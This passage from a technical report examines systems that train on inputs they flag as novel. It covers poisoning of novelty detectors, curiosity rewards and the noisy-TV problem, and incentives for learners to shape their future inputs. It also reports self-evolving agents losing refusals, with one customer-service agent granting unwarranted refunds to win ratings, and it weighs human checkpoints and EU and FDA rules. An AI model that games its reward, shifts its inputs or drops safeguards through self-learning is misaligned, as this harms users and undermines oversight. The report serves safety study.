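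Records of origin also let the system limit each source's share of the new inputs, which Kloft and Laskov's third result directly supports. A source that supplies at most 5% of them can move their detector's centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long it continues. Ten accounts controlled by the same attacker could supply 50% and move it by a full radius, so the limit depends on how well the system recognises that accounts belong together. The limit also has to apply to each proposed class, since a source with a tiny share of the whole stream could still supply every member of one cluster. Requiring several independent sources before creating a class would address this, but it would delay the discovery of classes that only one honest source has seen.

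Delaying training on flagged inputs allows time for other evidence to arrive, such as an antivirus company's verdict or a user's complaint. Amalapuram and colleagues found that waiting before adding samples to a replay store reduced the spread of wrong labels, but they tested labelling errors, not deliberate attacks. A delay alone would do little against traffic that changes slowly over several weeks. It also leaves the system unprotected for longer against malware that really is new.

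If poisoned data get through, engineers may be able to undo the update. Pawlak and colleagues save the model before each batch, measure how much training on the batch changes the model's internal responses, and restore the saved version if the change is unusually large. With a threshold taken from an early batch they assumed was clean, the test caught 80% of poisoned batches when every class was distorted and 60% when half the classes were. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but a test that never flagged a batch would have scored 92%, because 92% of the batches were clean.

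The same figures imply that about half the alarms were false in the first case and more than two-thirds in the second. If the system restored the saved model automatically, it would lose a batch of real new classes with each false alarm. Sending the batch to a person instead would avoid that loss, but only if the reviewer could see more than individual inputs. In the malware experiment, the planted files were harmless and the analysts labelled every one correctly. The number of files that came from one source or shared an odd feature might have revealed the attack, but an analyst can see that only by looking at the files together.

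## Can the loop change what a system pursues?

Even without an attacker, agents that learn from their own work have lost safety training and repeated harmful behavior from their own records. There is much weaker evidence that such a loop gives a system a new goal.

Suppose a customer-service agent is meant to refund faulty goods and keep customers' addresses private. After a year of learning from its own cases, it might count worn-out shoes as faulty, which would be a changed category, as in the earlier discussion of drift. It might give out addresses that it used to withhold, which would be lost safety training. Or it might work towards high customer ratings and give refunds as one way to get them. Only the last would be a changed objective. The table shows how to tell the three apart.

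| What changed | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | The agent mislabels inputs in a human-labelled test set but acts correctly when given the right label | It acts wrongly even with the right label |
| Safety training | It complies with harmful requests that an earlier version refused | The earlier version complied too |
| Objective | It works towards a different outcome in varied situations, and switches methods when one stops working | It only repeats old actions in cases like those it has stored |

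"Objective" can also mean the formula that engineers write to score a system during training. That formula stays the same in the experiments below, but the outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about may change.

### When novelty is the reward

In the systems described so far, novelty affects which inputs a model trains on, but the training itself rewards matching labels. Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning makes novelty the reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in a range of simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. A second network predicted the result of each action, and the agent's reward was

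r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is what the agent sees, a is its action, and φ(x′) is a compressed description of what it sees next. The reward is larger when the prediction network assigned a lower probability to φ(x′). That network trains on the same experience, so familiar places gradually stop yielding reward and the agent moves on.

One version of the agent scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although its training didn't use points. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But in a few games, a curious agent did worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because game designers reward players with new things to see as they progress. The agents gained points only as a side effect, in games where seeking novelty also raised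 the score.

A reward for surprise can favor something unpredictable but useless. Suppose an agent can press a button that switches a television to one of eight equally likely channels. Even a perfect predictor gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press earns a reward of −log(1/8), or about 2.08, however often the agent presses it. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict earns almost nothing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

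Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Without the television, agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television made the curious agents learn far more slowly, though some still learned to reach the reward consistently after long enough training.

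The television exposed a difference between what the formula rewarded (prediction error) and what the researchers wanted (exploration), but it did not change the agents' objective. The active-learning methods that kept selecting unanswerable questions failed in a similar way. A system that could choose where to look for novel inputs might also keep returning to a faulty camera.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

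- The earliest, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random channels never become more predictable, so they earn nothing.
- Another describes each scene only by features that help to infer the agent's own actions. This can filter out a television that the agent does not control, but it fails if the agent has the remote control.
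- Random network distillation asks the agent's predictor to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current scene. The same scene always has the same correct answer, so the predictor no longer has to guess what comes next. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable starting network, and that the reward fades as the predictor learns to generalise.
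- Other methods try to reward only uncertainty that more experience could reduce. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

### Memory that stores surprises

Some language models use surprise to decide what to remember. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a Google design with a small memory network that keeps learning while the model reads. For each new piece of text xₜ, the memory M changes as follows:

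Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The loss ℓ measures how badly the memory's stored associations fit the new text. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, is large when the fit is poor, so surprising text changes the memory more. The factor θ sets the weight of the new surprise, and η sets how much of the previous update carries over. If η is 0.5 and a surprising sentence causes an update of size 8, the next three updates are 4, 2 and 1 if nothing after it is surprising. This helps the model retain what follows a surprise. A separate decay mechanism gradually clears old material.

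*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) uses the example of a banana peel appearing in a financial report. The memory prioritizes it because it is unexpected, whether or not it matters. A false statement could be just as surprising as an important fact. One later variant, YAAD, responds less strongly to large errors, so a single typo has less influence. But like the outlier filters discussed earlier, it may also discount important new information.

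These memories usually don't create a lasting loop, and *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, notes that typically no learning carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. The memory may also learn little on its own. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans and found that the memory helped the model connect separate parts of a text. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles, accuracy barely changed over 50 passes and then slowly declined.

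*TIMA* (2026) gives an agent a memory that keeps training on records of the agent's own tasks, which makes it closer to the feedback loops this report covers. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) instead stores each new concept once as a prototype, so later updates cannot overwrite it. Its surprise score also lets the system decline to answer.

The Titans experiments measured abilities such as recall and forecasting, not safety. The nearest safety evidence concerns models that temporarily update their weights before each answer. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that such updates can weaken refusals even when the model trains only on the user's prompt, though two larger models hardly changed. The weights reset after every answer, so the damage cannot build up.

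### Gaining by changing future inputs

A system can sometimes improve its score by changing the inputs it will receive. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can learn its readers' tastes or narrow them until they are easy to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. It occurs in the world that supplies the model's data, unlike self-induced drift, which happens inside the model.

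Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests of when a learner would take advantage of this. In the first, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance later. If that variance is well above 0.25, the learner can reduce its total error by guessing badly on purpose.

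The second test is a game in which the learner's reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers wanted learners to consider only the current round, so the correct behaviour was to defect. Cooperation was the warning sign because it meant a learner was giving up reward now to improve future conditions.

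Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner still trained only on its current reward. In the game, learners that had already cooperated faced better conditions and scored higher, so the procedure copied them.

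Even without a copying step, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after it had cooperated and the reward for defecting after it had defected. This made cooperating seem more rewarding in the current round than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than an equally accurate recommender trained ordinarily. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the results do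 not show how strong the effects are in real life.

The proposed fix, context swapping, moves learners among several copies of the environment, so when one learner improves future conditions, another benefits. This brought unwanted behaviour close to ordinary levels in the small tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

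In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a different training procedure led to different behaviour even though the scoring formula stayed the same. Something similar could happen if engineers ran several copies of a system that learns from inputs it flagged as novel, and kept whichever copy agreed best with its own labels. That rule would favour a copy that had merged difficult classes or discarded difficult inputs. Krueger and colleagues did not test this kind of system.

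### Agents that learn from their own work

Self-evolving agents are language-model systems that carry out tasks and then update themselves using the results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memories, tools or workflows.

One experiment changed models' weights using Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Two models trained this way for 200 steps were tested every ten steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses trended downward, even though the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

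An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. The share it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harmful requests completed.

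The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In one, an agent with a record of calming patients suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models copied past successes against the interests of users or others in over 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model made an unsafe choice. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the 60% figure does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

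In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe answers rose suddenly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, but the simulation suggests that one misleading success can have a large effect.

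Workflow changes also caused losses. One automatically improved workflow produced three answers and tended to select the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful. The table compares the remedies the researchers tried.

| Remedy | Measure | Before the agent changed | After it changed | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training after self-training | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
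| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The same instruction | Unsafe choices in the written cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Adding a safety instruction to the step that selects an answer | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety. Shao and colleagues also found that agents often wrote tools with security flaws and later reused them. They proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

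### Tests from 2026

Other teams have since found similar effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave agents memories drawn only from harmless tasks (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). All seven language models they tested then complied with more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories mattered more than the length of the prompt.

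Some of the increase in unsafe results came from greater competence. Memories turned some household tasks from safe to unsafe, and in 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, they had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The earlier version may have been safe only because it couldn't finish the task. Storing examples of refusals reduced harmful behaviour but made agents refuse more harmless requests.

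*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired personal-assistant agents that updated themselves with otherwise identical agents that did not. The updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. That contrast is a misleading estimate of risk because the researchers had searched for tests that only the updating agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the updating agents failed 32% and the others 24%. The updating agents also completed more tasks in the selected tests, 47% compared with 36%.

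Skills that AI agents save can carry harm into later conversations. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted harmful tasks among ordinary ones, then cleared everything except the skills that agents had written for themselves. Harm reappeared during harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Because the harmful tasks were planted deliberately, the study shows that harm can persist but doesn't show that it would arise spontaneously.

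### How far the agent results carry over

These agents learned from completed tasks, feedback or tasks they had made for themselves, not from inputs they had flagged as novel. The results therefore apply only partly to systems that learn from unfamiliar inputs. For example, a malware classifier doesn't refuse requests, so the findings about losing refusals don't apply to it.

The self-training results are more relevant here than the copying results, because catastrophic forgetting can occur regardless of why a system chose its training examples. The copying results depend on records that link an action to success, whereas a novelty flag only marks an input as unfamiliar. An agent that saved surprising cases together with customer ratings would have both kinds of information, and could be more exposed to both forgetting and copying.

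### Forgetting, imitation or a new goal?

Most of these failures could have happened without any change of goal if the agents forgot their safety training or imitated examples in their prompts. For the memory experiments, imitation is the better explanation, because the models' weights did not change and the unsafe choices in Shao and colleagues' written cases disappeared without the stored histories.

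An experiment on tool use supports the same conclusion. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. After the model had seen five easy problems in its prompt, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. The researchers describe such changes as a shift towards self-interested strategies that earn more reward. But the scoring deducted only 0.5 units more for using the tool than for reasoning without it, and awarded 5 units for a correct answer to a hard problem. The model therefore saved about 0.2 units per problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 through lower accuracy. A model pursuing reward would have earned more by continuing to use the tool, so a habit picked up from the easy problems explains the result better.

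Forgetting is consistent with the results of the self-training experiments. Absolute-Zero's training rewarded progress on coding tasks but not refusals of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues describe the computer-using agent's loss of caution as catastrophic forgetting.

The customer-service agent comes closer to having a new goal, because it seemed to connect refunds with high ratings. To test this, researchers could make refunds lower the ratings and give the agent another way to raise them. If it kept granting refunds, it would be repeating a habit. If it switched to the other method across varied situations, that would be evidence that it was pursuing ratings. The behaviour Shao and colleagues report fits either explanation.

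In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, some learners gave up immediate reward for better conditions later. Forgetting and imitation don't explain this, because the learners had no safety training to forget and no examples to copy. But in the cooperation game that used population-based training, each learner's policy was a single adjustable number, so it could hardly represent a goal. The change came from the procedure that selected which learners to copy.

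The right repair depends on why the system's behaviour changed. If it is imitating misleading memories, deleting them may be enough. If it has forgotten its safety training, developers need to retrain it or return to an earlier version. Both repairs may fail if the selection procedure favours the wrong behaviour, because the procedure can produce that behaviour again. Imitation can also become harder to reverse if developers later train a model's weights on the agent's records, since deleting the memories would no longer remove the behaviour.

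## Where should people check, and what does the law require?

People can check a system that trains on inputs it flagged as novel at four points: before an input enters the training set, when the system creates a new class, before an updated model goes into service, and after release. Each check misses errors that another would catch, and reviewers rarely have time for all of them. The EU has a rule aimed directly at feedback loops, but it will not apply before December 2027 and largely lets developers choose which checks to use.

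### The case for learning without engineers

Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, argue that a deployed system should start and run its own learning. They call their framework SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation). Their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it meets a guest it does not recognise, it asks for their name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise them, without an engineer's help.

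Several modules determine how the robot responds to something new. One assesses whether the new thing is relevant to the robot's job, so the robot ignores a person without luggage. Another compares the new thing with what the system has already learned, and a third plans a response. If the new thing looks like a dog, the robot can alert a hotel employee, ask what it is and photograph it for training. A risk module assesses the danger of each response. When the system cannot identify something, it takes a low-risk default action, which for a self-driving car means slowing down or stopping.

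The main advantage of learning without engineers is speed. With an ordinary model, which learns nothing between retrainings, the robot would treat a returning guest as a stranger until engineers updated it. Labels from people on the spot are also free, and Liu and colleagues expect them to be more accurate than automatic clustering. The number of inputs can also make expert review impractical. Reviewing every Windows malware detection, for example, would take thousands of analysts.

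SOLA still depends on guests, passengers and employees for many of its labels, and some of them know the answer better than others. A guest knows his own name. In another example, a self-driving car asks its passenger about a black patch on the road, learns that it is tar, and then asks what to do. The passenger may recognise tar without knowing how well the tyres will grip it.

Liu and colleagues also describe a working chatbot called CML that carries out typed commands. If it cannot interpret "turn off the light in the kitchen", it shows the user three options: switching the light off, switching it on or changing its colour. It then stores the phrase with the action the user picks and applies that pairing to every user's later commands, so one person's wrong choice could affect everyone.

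CML limits how many questions it asks, and if it has no good guess, it asks the user to rephrase instead of offering random options. These risk controls protect the user's patience and confidence in the system, but they do not check whether the answer was right. This hardly matters for a light switch, because the user can see the mistake and correct it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning by trial and error while driving is very dangerous, because a car cannot undo its actions. They also accept that a system will inevitably pick up some false knowledge and will need a way to find and revise it. They say little work exists on this problem.

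### The case for mandatory checks

The argument for requiring human checks is that a system cannot reliably measure its own accuracy using labels it produced. For example, people discovered that NELL's precision was falling only when they checked a sample. A built-in risk module can have the same weakness. If a model gives a fox a 0.96 probability of being a dog, the system never starts the steps for handling something new, and a risk estimate calculated from that probability would be low.

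Human reviewers are slow and expensive, miss errors and often accept the system's suggestions. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Walter adds that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. When the new input is malware that is already spreading, waiting for approval also gives it time to spread further.

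Supporters of both positions would let people supply labels, and they accept that some actions are too dangerous to learn by trial and error. They disagree mainly on whether a system may use what it has learned before anyone outside the loop has measured the effect. The right choice depends on which errors a check can find and the resources the check requires.

### Four checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in the loop where a person must approve, correct or measure something before learning continues.

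| Checkpoint | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an input enters the training set | Wrong labels on flagged inputs | New inputs that the detector accepted as known; planted inputs with correct labels | Reviewing time for every flag |
| When the system creates and names a class | Clusters that mix classes, split one class or reflect only lighting or background | Classes too rare to form a cluster; a few wrong members in a good cluster | Expert time, and a delay before the class is usable |
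| Before an updated model goes into service | Forgetting, extra false alarms and lower accuracy on tested classes | Errors in classes missing from the test set; attacks aimed at a single input | Labelling new test examples, and slower updates |
| After release, through random audits and rollback | New inputs that the detector missed; gradual drift | Rare errors, unless the sample is large | Many reviews for each error found; storage for old versions |

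Checking every flagged input is the most thorough way to keep wrong labels out, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. In the earlier base-rate example, the system flagged 925 of 10,000 inputs. If those inputs arrived in one week, a reviewer who could check 80 a day, as malware analysts can, would need more than 11 working days to check that week's flags.

Reviewing whole classes takes less time. Suppose the 925 flags form 20 clusters and a reviewer looks at ten random members of each, or 200 in total. If half of a cluster belongs to an old class, the chance that all ten examples look right is about 0.1%. If a tenth of the cluster is wrong, that chance rises to 35%, and the reviewer would need 29 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Reviewers can therefore stop a badly mixed class by checking a small sample, but they will often miss light contamination.

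Someone must also decide whether the cluster should be a class at all. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the SOLA paper, gives the example of a system that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens and then meets a tiger. The system could add the tiger to "animal" or start a new class, depending on what it is for. The paper notes that people normally make this decision.

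A test before release can measure the effect of many labels at once, including ones that nobody reviewed. But comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a slow decline. If a rule lets each update lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy, the model could be ten points worse after 20 updates even though every version passed. Comparing each update with the original model as well would reveal the decline, provided the test set also includes recent inputs and examples of the discovered classes.

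### What rollback has to restore

Audits after release are useful only if engineers can act on the findings. Rolling a system back to an earlier version may require more than restoring the model's weights. A system that learns from novelty also stores a list of classes, prototypes, detection thresholds, replay examples and pseudo-labels. If the bad pseudo-labels stay in storage, the restored model can learn the same mistake in the next update.

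Suppose a system learns a false class in week 3 and an audit finds it in week 8. Engineers would have to restore the version from week 2 and remove the false class's examples. They would also have to recheck the labels from weeks 4 to 8, because models that had already learned the false class assigned them. They can do this if they have records of the inputs used in each update. Without those records, the safest option is to discard everything the system learned after week 2, including real new classes.

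Rollback cannot reverse decisions the system has already made. If a detector let malware through in week 5, restoring an earlier version will not clean the infected computers.

### Dividing reviewers' time

In the base-rate example, 475 of the 925 flagged inputs belong to known classes. The detector accepted the other 9,075 inputs as known, but 50 of them belong to new classes. Reviewers can find those 50 only by checking unflagged inputs. A random audit samples from all inputs, flagged or not, but the rest of this example assumes that reviewers handle the flags separately and draw the audit only from the unflagged inputs.

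If reviewers audit n unflagged inputs, the chance that they find at least one of the 50 is approximately

1 − (1 − 50/9,075)ⁿ

An audit of 100 inputs has about a 42% chance. Raising that to 95% takes about 540 inputs, which would take one reviewer nearly seven days at 80 a day.

Now suppose the team can review only 500 inputs a week. In the table, we assume that reviewers choose inputs at random within each group and make no mistakes.

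| Flags reviewed | Unflagged inputs reviewed | False flags found, on average | Missed new inputs found, on average | Chance of finding at least one missed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 257 | 0 | 0% |
| 400 | 100 | 205 | 0.6 | 42% |
| 250 | 250 | 128 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 2.8 | 94% |

Reviewing a flagged input is about 93 times as likely to uncover an error as reviewing an unflagged one, so reviewers would correct the most labels by checking only flagged inputs. But they would then have no way to tell whether the detector was missing 50 new inputs or 500. It makes sense to reserve a fixed part of the budget for auditing unflagged inputs, mainly to measure what the detector misses, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

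If the team uses 100 of its 500 weekly reviews for the audit, it corrects about 51 fewer flags a week. If the detector keeps missing new inputs at the same rate, six weekly audits of 100 together have a 96% chance of finding at least one missed input. A team that wants an answer within a week needs a much larger sample.

An audit that finds no errors is weak reassurance. If the team checks 100 unflagged inputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged inputs are new. That could still be about 270 inputs, which would mean the detector was missing more than a third of all new inputs instead of a tenth.

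Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on inputs just below the novelty threshold. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged inputs closest to the threshold contain 30 of the 50 missed ones. Reviewing 100 of those 1,000 would find three missed inputs on average, five times as many as a random audit of the same size. But this method would never find the other 20, which the detector scores as clearly familiar and which may do the most damage to the old classes. A team could use both methods, provided it estimates the detector's miss rate only from the random sample.

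Finding one missed input can also help reviewers correct the labels of others. If the input belongs to a new malware family, reviewers can search the remaining unflagged files for similar ones and may find most of the family.

### Stakes, reversibility and speed

If an update raises the error rate by one percentage point in a system that handles 10,000 inputs a week, it causes 100 extra mistakes a week, or 600 in total if the team takes six weeks to find the problem. For the hotel robot, these might be awkward greetings that staff can apologise for, so occasional audits and rollback may be enough. If the mistakes could injure people, the update needs testing before release, because rolling it back would not undo the injuries.

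Changes that widen what a system accepts as known also deserve stricter checks than changes that send more inputs to people. A security system that wrongly learns to treat harmless traffic as suspicious creates extra work, but analysts will see the alerts and can correct the error. If it learns to treat an attack as normal, it may stop showing analysts the evidence they would need to notice the mistake.

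Frequent updates leave less time to find problems. A system that updates weekly would update six times during the six weeks of audits in the example above, so engineers would need to keep at least six earlier versions. If it updates after every input, people cannot approve each change. Engineers could instead let a separate copy learn continuously and put a tested version into service once a day. The version in use would then be up to a day out of date, which may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for stopping a fast-moving attack.

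Some checks are quick enough to run at every update. Entering a PIN before a face-recognition system changes its template takes the owner a few seconds. A system could also update known classes automatically within tested limits but require a person's approval to add a new class, since a new class changes what the detector flags later.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. A classifier for bird photographs would normally be in neither group.

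The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must remove or minimise the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect its later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

The rule seems to fit a system that trains on its own pseudo-labels, but Article 15 does not define "biased". If the word covers any systematic error, the rule would apply to a classifier that repeatedly learns to mislabel one disease as another. If it covers only unfair treatment of groups of people, the rule would not apply to many self-training errors. Those errors would still fall under another part of the article, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

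Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and developers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system keeps learning, the stated figure could become outdated, so the developer would need some way to measure later versions. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning. But the article sets no accuracy threshold, testing schedule or minimum number of human reviews. The closest it comes to rollback is a mention of "backup or fail-safe plans", which are optional. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

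Human oversight has its own rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

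Article 14 concerns the system's operation and output, and does not expressly require anyone to approve a training label, a new class or an update. A doctor could override a wrong diagnosis while the system kept that diagnosis as a pseudo-label. Unless the developer uses the override to correct the training data, the system could repeat the mistake with greater confidence. The article's most specific check requires two qualified people, with some exceptions, to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but does not require them to approve what the system learns from the match.

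### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment to establish whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Repeated assessments could make continual learning impractical, so the Act has an exception, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the developer planned them by the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

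According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the exception covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment.

The exception suits a system that gets better at recognising classes it already has. It is harder to apply to class discovery, because a developer cannot describe an unknown class in advance. The developer could instead describe the procedure for adding classes, for example by specifying which kinds the system may add and which tests each class must pass. It is unclear from the article whether this is enough.

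According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* page, developers assess their own systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas through internal control, without an outside body. Biometrics is the exception, but a developer can still choose internal control there if it has applied the relevant standards. Developers of regulated products follow the assessment procedures in the laws for those products.

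### When the EU rules apply

A regulation reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page amended the Act on 27 July 2026. The regulation moved the start date for the requirements in Articles 14 and 15 from the general date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

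The amendment did not change the exception for planned changes or postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43. But assessments under that article check whether systems meet requirements that are not yet in force, so the article can have little practical effect until they are.

Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not settle whether changes a system learns by retraining itself count as changes in design, although after a year of weekly updates the system may behave very differently from the version its developer first sold.

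The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15, for products covered by other safety laws that give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance and a template for the plans developers use to monitor high-risk systems after release. The amended rule requires such a plan but does not itself require random audits.

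### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get planned changes authorised in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that they submit a plan with their application to market the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

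Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA had broadened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, and that a plan should cover only a limited number of changes. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. They should be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. The plan should also specify whether updates will be automatic or manual and whether every device will receive the same ones. Differences in updates matter for devices that learn locally, because two hospitals could end up with versions that make different mistakes.

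Suppose a device recognises three types of skin lesion. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new pictures of those types, provided that each update misses no more melanomas than the original on a test set labelled by dermatologists. Suppose the device then groups some unfamiliar pictures into a fourth type. The manufacturer could hardly have described that type or collected test images of it in advance. US law firm Ballard Spahr's article *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) explains that changes outside the plan require a new submission, so the manufacturer would probably need one before using the fourth type.

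The guidance itself is not binding. An appendix to the FDA's December 2024 version gives data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures as examples of what a plan can cover. The manufacturer proposes the details, and the FDA decides whether they are adequate. The table compares the EU and FDA rules at each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA guidance on change control plans | Left to the developer |
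|---|---|---|---|
| Before an input enters the training set | Measures against feedback loops and, where appropriate, poisoning | Data management as part of the plan | How many inputs people review, and which ones |
| When the system creates a class | New assessment if the change is substantial and the developer did not plan it | New submission if the change is outside the plan | Whether to allow new classes, and who names them |
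| Before an updated model goes into service | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Performance evaluation and update procedures | Test sets and pass marks, which the FDA reviews as part of the plan |
| After release | Monitoring plan, human override and a way to stop the system | Ways to reduce the risks of planned changes | Size of random audits and, under the EU rules, whether to prepare for rollback |

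The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the EU AI Act, developers in most Annex III areas will assess their own plans, so outsiders may not examine a self-updating system's safeguards until after release.
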